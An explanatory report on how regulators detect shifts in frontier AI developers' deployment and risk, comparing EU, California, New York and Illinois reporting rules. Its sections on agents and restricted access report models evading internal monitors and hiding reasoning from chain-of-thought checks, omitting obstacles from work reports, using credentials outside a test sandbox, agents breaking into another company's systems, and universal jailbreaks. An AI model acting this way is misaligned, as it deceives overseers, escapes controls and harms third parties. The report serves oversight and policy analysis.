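# How regulators detect changes in frontier AI developers' deployment and risk

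## What counts as a shift in a developer's deployment or risk profile?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They rarely leave a model unchanged after launch. They open it to new customers, connect it to new tools, loosen or tighten its safeguards, and use it for more of their own work. Any of these changes can alter what might go wrong, how often and how badly. Several public bodies in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom now monitor these developers. In this report, "oversight bodies" refers to all of them, including any that cannot compel a company to act.

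Each law sets its own threshold for who counts as a frontier developer. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and places heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

### The deployment model

A developer's deployment model is how it puts its models to use. Five dimensions describe it: who has access, which tools and permissions the model has, how long the model acts without a human, how widely it is used, and which safeguards apply.

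Access to a model ranges from a handful of employees to anyone with a browser. Restricted access falls between these, with the developer releasing the model or some of its capabilities only to selected users.

Tools and permissions matter most for agents, which are models that repeatedly gather context, take an action and observe the outcome. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for everything an agent can reach through its tools, permissions and the systems it can communicate with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates access to a channel, such as an internet connection, from permission to do something with it, such as running code or starting a payment. It also adds criticality, the importance of the systems the agent acts on. Criticality belongs under this dimension because permission to edit files matters much more on a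 payment server than on a test machine.

A model can act without a human for anywhere from seconds to days. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers report this time on roughly that scale. Breadth of use covers the number of users, the number of tasks and the computing power behind them. Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its output, monitoring and human review. They can differ a great deal between two copies of one model. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request.

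Regulators have reason to track these changes even though developers and outside testers already evaluate the models, because a product's risk also depends on how it is deployed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) distinguishes the risk of an agent with read-only credentials in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) from that of the same product with production credentials. The paper therefore attaches its assessments to a deployment, identified by the model version, the tools, the credentials, the operating environment, an accountable owner and the period in which that configuration was in force.

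Some evidence suggests that configuration can matter more than the choice of model. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) found that in small-firm deployments the model mattered far less than a configuration decision that the firm had probably never consciously made. This is weak evidence about frontier developers, because a developer's next model may be able to do things that its last one couldn't do under any configuration. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) makes a similar claim about agents that operate a computer, but offers its main example only as an illustration. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives a more modest reason for looking outside the model: researchers understand a model's capabilities and tendencies poorly, but anyone with access to the settings can list and restrict its permissions.

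### The risk profile

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A developer's risk profile is the kinds, likelihood and severity of harm that all its models and practices could cause at a given time. Laws on frontier AI cover a fairly narrow range of harms. New York's law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, names four risks that signatories must always assess. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

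A developer's risk profile can worsen while its model stays the same. For example, a hypothetical developer, Larch, offers a model in a chat window in January. By June it offers the same weights (the numerical parameters set in training) as an agent with network access.

| Dimension | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone with an account | Business customers and Larch's own engineers |
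| Tools and permissions | None; the model returns text | Runs commands, edits files, opens network connections |
| Time without a human | One answer | Up to six hours |
| Breadth of use | One million answers a day | One million commands a day |
| Safeguards | A filter on every answer | A filter on the opening instruction; staff sample the logs weekly |

If one output in 100,000 is a command that would damage a machine or give outsiders access to it, Larch's model produces ten such commands a day in both months. In January a user has to copy the command and run it. If one user in fifty does so, the model causes an accident about once every five days, mostly on the user's own laptop. In June the agent runs all ten. Accidents are now fifty times as likely, and the damage can spread to whatever the agent can reach. The agent could also break into someone else's network, which a chat window cannot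 do on its own. A test of the model alone would give the same score in both months.

The numbers are made up, and assuming a constant error rate probably understates Larch's risk, because six-hour tasks put a model in situations that never arise when it gives single answers. Larch also narrowed access between the two dates. The five dimensions can move in opposite directions, so someone has to judge the net effect.

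### Sudden change, gradual change and change of mix

If Larch had made its switch on one day, with an announcement, that would have been a sudden change. Sudden changes usually involve a new model. An observer can compare new measurements with the developer's state before the change, which is called the baseline.

It could also have reached that point in steps. In February the engineers let the agent read the company's code, in March they let it write code, in April they let it start training runs, and in May they stop requiring approval for its smaller edits. Nobody at Larch decides to deploy an autonomous agent. Kwon and Casper describe this pattern in internal systems, which can go from experiments to tools the company relies on without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. They add that the model itself may also change, since a company can keep fine-tuning it on its own data.

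Whether a gradual increase in risk triggers a new assessment can depend on the baseline used to measure it. Suppose a rule treats a rise of 25% or more in the expected rate of accidents as a material change, meaning a change large enough to require a new assessment or report. If a developer's changes raise that rate by 10% each month, it will be about 3.1 times its starting level after a year (1.1^12), yet no single month's rise will meet the threshold. If the rule instead compares each month with the starting level, the third monthly rise will meet the threshold because the total increase will have reached 33%.

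A change in the mix of deployments is even harder to spot, because no single deployment has to change. Suppose Larch's agents cause one harmful event per million tasks for customers and five per million inside the company, where they have wider permissions and fewer filters. If a share *s* of all tasks runs internally, the average rate per million is 5*s* + (1 − *s*). That is 1.8 at 20% internal use and 3.0 at 50%. The average risk per task has risen by two thirds, although each deployment is as safe as before. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose the share of their computing used internally because a shift towards internal use can also show how fast a company is automating its own research. Such a figure is an indicator, a quantity measured repeatedly because changes in it may signal a change in risk.

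The definition of internal deployment affects how much of this mix an outsider could see. Kwon and Casper reserve the term for systems available only within the company that developed them. Charnock and colleagues object that a model on public sale may also do safety-critical work inside the company, so they define internally deployed models by their tasks. The broader definition seems right for detecting change, because under the narrower one a model would drop out of the internal count on the day of its public release, even if staff kept using it with the same permissions. Internal deployment here therefore means any use of a model inside the company that built it, including use to build later models.

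Gradual changes and changes of mix give a regulator no launch date to react to, partly for legal reasons. A reporting trigger is the event, date or threshold that obliges a developer to report, and the most familiar triggers are product events. Under the AI Act, placing a model on the market means making it available for the *first* time, which happens only once. New York's law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so giving the company's own staff a more powerful agent does not count. Both regimes have other requirements, including periodic summaries and updates to earlier assessments, but the developer largely decides which changes are big enough to matter.

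The other part is commercial, since customers need stable versions and notice of changes, which leads developers to give external products version numbers and release notes. Kwon and Casper point out that developers face no such pressure with internal systems. Staff can adjust these systems daily, connect them to one another or split them into variants, and outsiders have no reviews or complaints to learn from.

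This question bears on a dispute over whether the law should target developers, models or uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should cover large developers as entities rather than particular models or their uses. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) focuses on models but uses the term broadly. A "model" can include several versions with different tools or safeguards if they jointly create a risk, and "use" includes the developer's own. These definitions are broad enough to cover many gradual changes. When the change is in how deployment is divided among several models, the developer as a whole looks like the better unit, because the shares add up to a whole only at that level.

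### The oversight bodies

Five bodies recur in any account of who might notice.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act and has the strongest powers on paper. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can issue requests for information (formal demands for documents or answers from a company), obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

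SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires developers to send incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks of internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency. Kwon and Casper found nothing in the law that would let the state check a summary against the underlying data.

New York's new office, inside the Department of Financial Services, will collect similar reports once the state's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office can write rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, which gives it more discretion than California's office has. It can fine developers only $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration, but the state's Attorney General can seek up to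 $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones when developers fail to report.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, cannot compel developers to cooperate and depends on agreements with them. In the UK's *Government response on cyber security for AI*, ministers promised binding requirements for the few companies that build the most powerful systems, but no such law was in force by October 2026.

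The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce, likewise tests models by agreement.

These bodies should be judged by the access they get as well as by their legal power. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. The government testers found universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards on almost any request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. A quarterly summary would not have revealed these jailbreaks. However, companies grant this access by agreement and can also withhold it.

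### From a change to a response

Supervision is oversight in which officials can obtain non-public information from a company and have discretion over how to act on it. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills takes the idea from banking, where supervisors read internal documents, interview staff and can require changes when a pattern worries them. An official enforcing a fixed rule checks whether Larch filed its summary on time, while a supervisor can ask why Larch's agent no longer needs approval for its edits and act on the answer even if no rule mentions approvals.

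That discretion also makes people uneasy about supervision. Wills warns of arbitrary decisions, officials who grow too deferential to companies that could pay them far more, uncertainty for the industry, and confidential files that attract hackers. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he accepts supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal and the goal outweighs the dangers of discretion. He believes frontier AI meets both conditions. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, builds on his case and emphasizes continuity.

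By this definition, the EU AI Office comes closest to being a supervisor, while California's office is closer to a recipient of mandatory reports. The British and American institutes see non-public material but cannot order developers to act on what they find.

Whatever powers the oversight body has, several steps come between a change and the government's response. Suppose that Larch gives its agent write access to company code on 3 February 2026. The change produces no *signal* until 20 March, when the agent deletes a customer's records and an engineer finds the cause in the logs. A *report* reaches the oversight body on 2 April. Officials then have to make a *judgement* about whether this was a stray accident or the risk has moved from its baseline. They can take *action* only after that, such as asking a question, demanding tighter permissions or imposing a fine.

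Detection lag is the time between a change or incident and when an oversight body learns of it. Larch's lag is 13 days if counted from the accident, but 58 days if counted from the change in permissions. If the agent had deleted nothing, the oversight body would still not know about that change.

Some of that time depends on where people look. A developer's safety framework, its published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks, may commit it to a review before it widens an agent's permissions. If so, the signal exists inside the company on 3 February. An outsider might pick it up there through an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues describe a limited precedent in which David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal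 system for monitoring agents and found several vulnerabilities new to the company.

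## How have frontier developers changed the way they deploy models?

In 2023 most people who used a frontier model typed questions into a chat window. By November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were selling agents that could work for hours or days, and both limited some capabilities to selected customers. Anthropic was also using its own model to write most of its code. Most public figures on these changes come from the companies, which each define them differently.

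### From chat to agents

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's own use of models changed. From 2023 to 2025, staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted the answers into a text editor. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent, as a research preview. By 2026, its agents could run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.

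Models' tools and permissions changed in steps, with the launch of each new agent product. The time that models work without a human grew gradually, and no company regularly publishes figures on it. The nearest substitute is METR's estimate of the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. Anthropic cites about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. These figures measure ability in tests, not how long customers leave an agent alone, and an agent may finish a 12-hour task in far less than 12 hours.

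The evidence on how people actually use the models is mostly anecdotal. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it described a project in which one of its engineers had asked the model to design an operating system. More than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days, according to TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'*. Anthropic chose that example to advertise the model, so it shows what is possible, but we can infer very little from it about typical use. OpenAI made a product decision the same month that is perhaps better evidence of where use is heading. TechRadar's *OpenAI just launched GPT-6.2* reported that ChatGPT subscribers could use the company's two new models in Work mode and in Codex, its coding agent, but not in Chat mode.

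This shift probably raised the risk of accidents because, as with Larch's agent, a bad command can run without anyone copying it out first. Developers added safeguards in response. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began monitoring for unauthorised behaviour in all of the model's external work with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

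The same document also describes weaknesses in the monitoring. Part of it depends on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI thus found that a safeguard it had added might work less well on the new model. In a later release, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also more often omitted obstacles they had met from their reports on their work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). This matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent's user may see little of the work except the report.

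### From general release to restricted access

In February 2026, OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, a small programme that let users who verified their identity use more capable models for security work. By April the company was extending it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, and users in the top tier could use a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

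Anthropic went further that month and withheld its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners for the model, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first.

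Access then widened and narrowed several times. The announcements on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page include an expansion to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, a period when the successor model Mythos 5 was unavailable, and its return to a set of US organisations after the government lifted export controls. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that OpenAI launched the model in June to about 20 partners approved by Washington. In *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, ABC News (2026) attributed the restriction to a request from the administration. Part of the US government therefore knew of this change before the public did, but officials in Brussels, London or Sacramento may not have.

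By the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI were each offering one model under two sets of rules. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply to use Mythos. OpenAI released Astra to paying users but reserved its advanced cyber features for a group of testers, and planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" cyber threshold in its safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Some of OpenAI's published test results reflect Daybreak Blue access, so they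 overstate what an ordinary subscriber could do with Astra.

In this arrangement, the safeguards can change even if the same people have access. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, including drops of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which may well be true, but the percentage isn't enough to confirm it. Suppose the old filter blocked 1,000 requests, of which 100 were dangerous. A filter with 55% fewer blocks would stop 450. The other 550 might all be harmless, or 50 of them might be dangerous. An outsider would need to know how many dangerous requests each filter missed.

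In the same month, OpenAI instead tightened the default cyber restrictions on GPT-6.2, accepting that the new models would be less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work, Infobae reported.

Restricting access probably lowers the risk of misuse, since fewer people can try, but it also reduces outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper list the signals that outsiders get from an ordinary release: user reports, researchers' analysis, press coverage and attention from competitors. If only vetted customers can use a capability, only they can produce most of these signals, and those who want to keep their access may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses the developer. Outside testing makes up for part of this. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and a firm called Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. But a few evaluators testing before launch are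 unlikely to find the rare failures that millions of users would encounter afterwards.

Vetting customers also does little to prevent accidents. OpenAI distinguishes misuse by malicious users from unauthorised actions a model takes by itself, and notes that the second danger exists during internal development as well as after release. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security. If the decline carries over to real work, it reduced accident risk by far more than vetting customers could. It may not carry over, because Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than earlier Claude models did.

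### From outside products to internal deployment

Anthropic's figures for code are the best-known sign of how heavily a developer relies on its own models. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. If the starting share was 3%, it rose by an average of about five percentage points a month. Anthropic could have reported a launch on the first day, but no later date marks when Claude became the main author.

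The public learned of the rise through differing claims. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn, articles quoted him as saying that this had happened at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed this, on the understanding that the figure was not true of the company as a whole. In January 2026 a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company-wide share was between 70% and 90%. The figure of more than 80% came after that. Someone who followed only the headlines might have concluded that Anthropic was relying on Claude slightly less.

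Most of this difference comes from how the figures were defined. Anthropic's leaders included scripts and experimental code in their estimates of 90% or more. The later figure covers only lines merged into production that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its attribution misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not attributed to Claude include automatically generated code that no human wrote. The essay also draws on internal data that the company had not reported before, so an oversight body that wanted a baseline in early 2025 would probably have had to ask for one.

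Google's series is even harder to compare. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he put the share at well over 30%, but described this as code in which people had accepted suggestions from AI. Fortune reported that Microsoft's chief executive gave a figure of about 30% the same month. The same percentage could carry quite different risks, because an engineer who accepts suggestions line by line reads the code as it appears, while a change written entirely by an agent may get one review at the end.

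Anthropic found that human review had become a bottleneck as the volume of code grew, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can be merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. This is an improvement if human reviewers still check the code as carefully as they did before. If they come to rely on the tool, one version of Claude is checking another's work, and errors caused by a weakness they share could get through. The share of code that Claude writes would be the same in either case, so it can't show whether human review has become less careful.

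Developers have also given models more permissions internally. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an Anthropic engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster, and it found the cause in about two hours. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. They also quote Anthropic's statement that staff widely used Mythos in the later stages of the model's development. Developers can therefore deploy a model internally well before its public launch.

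Frontier developers mostly tightened their safeguards on internal use in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused work in its research clusters that let models run code or use tools with internet access. It later added stricter isolation, monitoring of the models' full activity, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. In November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company had briefly paused training its most capable systems and had recently resumed after cutting off the models' internet access.

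GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is the first public OpenAI model to reach the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems. Before expanding the model's internal use, OpenAI built a central system called Control Room that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on internal deployment. Companies have much more reason to announce a new safeguard than to announce that an engineer has stopped checking an agent's work, so the public record probably makes internal deployment look more cautious than it is.

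### Between closed and open weights

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone with suitable hardware run it. In February 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model only to researchers who applied, but someone leaked the weights within about a week. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for research and commercial use in July 2023, and kept publishing weights for later Llama models, including Llama 4 in April 2025. In July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

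A few days later, in August 2025, OpenAI moved in the opposite direction by publishing two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It kept its strongest models closed. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still did not reach the company's "High" threshold.

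Both decisions changed access in a single step, and a regulator could detect them just by reading the announcements. The effects are harder to track. Opening a model raises the risk of misuse because users can train out its safeguards. The developer has no logs of what users do with their copies, so it can't easily see misuse. Independent researchers can also examine an open model without the developer's permission. A company that decides to keep its next model closed still can't recall the weights people have already downloaded.

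| Movement | First public sign | Later measurement | Who published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat to agents | Claude Code preview, February 2025 | Over 1,000 agents on one project for eight days, announced November 2026 | Anthropic |
| General to restricted release, Anthropic | Mythos Preview for about 50 organisations, April 2026 | Mythos 5.2 by application; 55% fewer blocks on the public version, November 2026 | Anthropic |
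| General to restricted release, OpenAI | Trusted Access for Cyber, February 2026 | Astra's advanced cyber features for testers only, September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Internal deployment, Anthropic | Forecast that AI would write 90% of code, March 2025 | Over 80% of merged code, May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Internal deployment, Google | Over 25% of new code, October 2024 | Well over 30%, on a different description, April 2025 | Google |
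| Open weights, Meta | Llama 2, July 2023 | No measure of use; copies run outside the company | Meta |
| Closed to open weights, OpenAI | gpt-oss, August 2025 | No measure of use; copies run outside the company | OpenAI |

Every row depends on what a company chose to publish. Outsiders such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute have mostly tested what the models can do, so information about how much they are used comes from the developers themselves. Outsiders can measure use independently where the evidence is public. Fortune cites a study in the journal *Science* that examined Python functions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and estimated that AI now writes about 29% of those from the United States. Outsiders can't run the same study on Anthropic's or Google's private code.

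## Which changes must developers report, and when?

Anthropic chose when to tell the public how much of its code Claude writes. None of the main laws on frontier AI requires that figure, but they do require reports on other changes. The EU's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Illinois and New York laws impose no reporting duties until they take effect on 1 January 2027.

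All four regimes require reports on a schedule, after a change and after an incident. The schedules and incident deadlines are fairly precise, but the rules on which changes trigger a report are vaguer because each depends on a word such as "material" or "substantially".

### The European Union

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. The Code of Practice gives the details, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only this chapter, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.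 Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act, but they can demonstrate compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, so the Code's deadlines don't automatically apply to them.

The main document developers must submit is the model report, which is due to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the EU market. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The developer also describes how it has used the model, including to build, oversee or test other models.

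The AI Office can check that list against later events. If Larch wrote that its explanation assumes an engineer approves every training run, then removing that approval would, on Larch's own terms, be a reason to update the report. If Larch wrote only that the explanation assumes "appropriate oversight", almost no change would clearly be a reason to update. The Code doesn't specify how precise the conditions must be.

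A developer must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code's examples include:

- one of the listed conditions coming true
- further training, access to more tools or more computing power for each answer
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products
- a serious incident or a near miss, which is an event that could have become a serious incident but didn't.

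These examples would cover most of the changes that frontier developers made in 2026. However, whether a developer owes an update depends on whether its explanation still holds, not on the size of the change. A developer that had left a wide safety margin could give its agent many new permissions and reasonably conclude that it owed no update.

Before a developer offers a deliberately changed model on the market, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report. For other changes, including internal ones, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to do so. In both cases, it must send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

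The Code also requires an updated report at least every six months for each developer's most capable models on the market. This is the main protection against gradual change, because it doesn't depend on anyone deciding that a particular change was material. Developers can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model meets the Code's test for being as safe as an approved one. The update includes a log of what changed in the report and why, so officials don't have to compare the two versions line by line.

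Developers must separately review their safety frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework or their compliance with it has become materially inadequate. The review covers how the company develops and uses its models now and expects to over the next year. Developers must send the AI Office an unredacted copy of any updated framework within five business days of its approval, but the Code sets no such deadline for sending the review itself. If a review finds the framework adequate, the AI Office may therefore not learn of the changes the reviewers considered.

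Between reports, developers are supposed to run lighter tests at points they choose, such as a date, an amount of training or an expansion of access. Once a model is on the market, they are also supposed to monitor it for signs that its risks have become unacceptable. The Code's suggested methods include user feedback, bug bounties, searches of public forums and analysis of logs. Developers must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable marketed versions and to the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model passes the same safety test. Developers normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The findings could give the AI Office a second source of information, although the evaluators study the model and probably wouldn't see what permissions it has inside the company.

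Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights law.

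A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

On paper, the AI Office receives far more information than any American state, but it is less certain whether the office can use it all. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter warned in July 2025 that nobody at the office was assigned to track trends at the frontier, because its staff were few and constantly faced urgent deadlines.

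### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their wording, and California's came first. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that its duties were broad and not specific enough, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026.

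SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers, defined by the same revenue threshold as in New York, must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a modification is big enough to require disclosure. Large developers therefore set their own criteria for reporting modifications, though they must publish those criteria and can be fined for ignoring them.

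Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material modification, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company that wants to drop an approval step promised in its framework therefore has to disclose the change, but it can drop a step the framework never mentioned without telling anyone.

Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, which means they only have to summarise whatever assessments exist. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. Another provision requires the developer's framework to describe how it assesses internal risks, but the law doesn't say how often the developer must assess them or which changes should prompt a new assessment.

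California requires developers to report only four kinds of critical safety incident, within 15 days of discovering them. Developers must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Two of the four kinds, tampering with or theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Only this fourth kind can apply before anyone is harmed, so it is the most useful for early warning.

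The amended text published by the New York State Senate shortens the incident deadline to 72 hours. The period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. In California, a company still investigating an event could argue that it hasn't yet "discovered" a critical safety incident, but New York's wording makes that argument harder. New York also lets developers depart from the quarterly internal-use schedule only if its office agrees. The office can add reporting rules that require developers to send it their frameworks and, presumably, to notify it of particular internal changes.

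The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. It also has a 72-hour deadline and requires developers to send incident reports to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Developers seem to need the agency's agreement to use an alternative schedule for internal-use summaries, but the wording is awkward and a lawyer might read it differently. Most provisions start in 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

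The law's main innovation is its audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require them from independent third parties. Each year a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company and provide all the material reasonably necessary for the audit. This includes unredacted versions of published documents, so the auditor can see information that the state may not. The auditor reports on material deviations from the law's requirements and on the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

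An audit of this kind is good at finding broken commitments. Suppose Larch's framework requires a risk review before the company expands its agent's permissions. An auditor could compare the permission logs with the reviews and find that three reviews are missing. Without such a rule, the auditor might find that Larch complied fully even though its risk profile worsened all year.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file disclosure statements and renew them after a "material change". The statements must list the company's name, addresses, major owners and contacts, so a developer would have to refile after a change of ownership, but not after a change that affects risk, such as handing all its research to AI agents.

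The table sets out the four regimes. Duties in the New York and Illinois rows begin in 2027 unless the row gives a later date.

| Regime | Calendar triggers | Change triggers | Incident triggers | Internal deployment | Who decides what is material | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and Code | Model report every 6 months for top models on the market; framework review every 12 months | New model or deliberate change, before market release; any event that materially undermines the safety explanation | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | Included in reports on marketed models; no separate report for a model that never reaches the market | Developer, guided by the Code's examples; the AI Office can challenge it | AI Office; national authorities for some incidents |
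| California: SB 53 | Internal-use summary every 3 months or on the developer's schedule; yearly framework review | New or substantially modified model, at release; material framework change, within 30 days | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Summaries of any risk assessments | Developer, using criteria in its framework | Office of Emergency Services for summaries and incidents; public for other reports |
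| New York: RAISE Act | As California, but the office must agree to another schedule; disclosure statement every 2 years | As California; ownership and contact changes | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | As California; the office may add duties | Developer, subject to any rules from the office | Office in the Department of Financial Services; public |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Internal-use summary every 3 months or on an agreed schedule; yearly disclosure statement; yearly framework review and audit from 2028 | As California, with framework duties from 2028; ownership and contact changes | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | As California; audits check framework compliance from 2028 | Developer; an auditor checks compliance from 2028 | Emergency management agency; Attorney General for incidents and audits; public |

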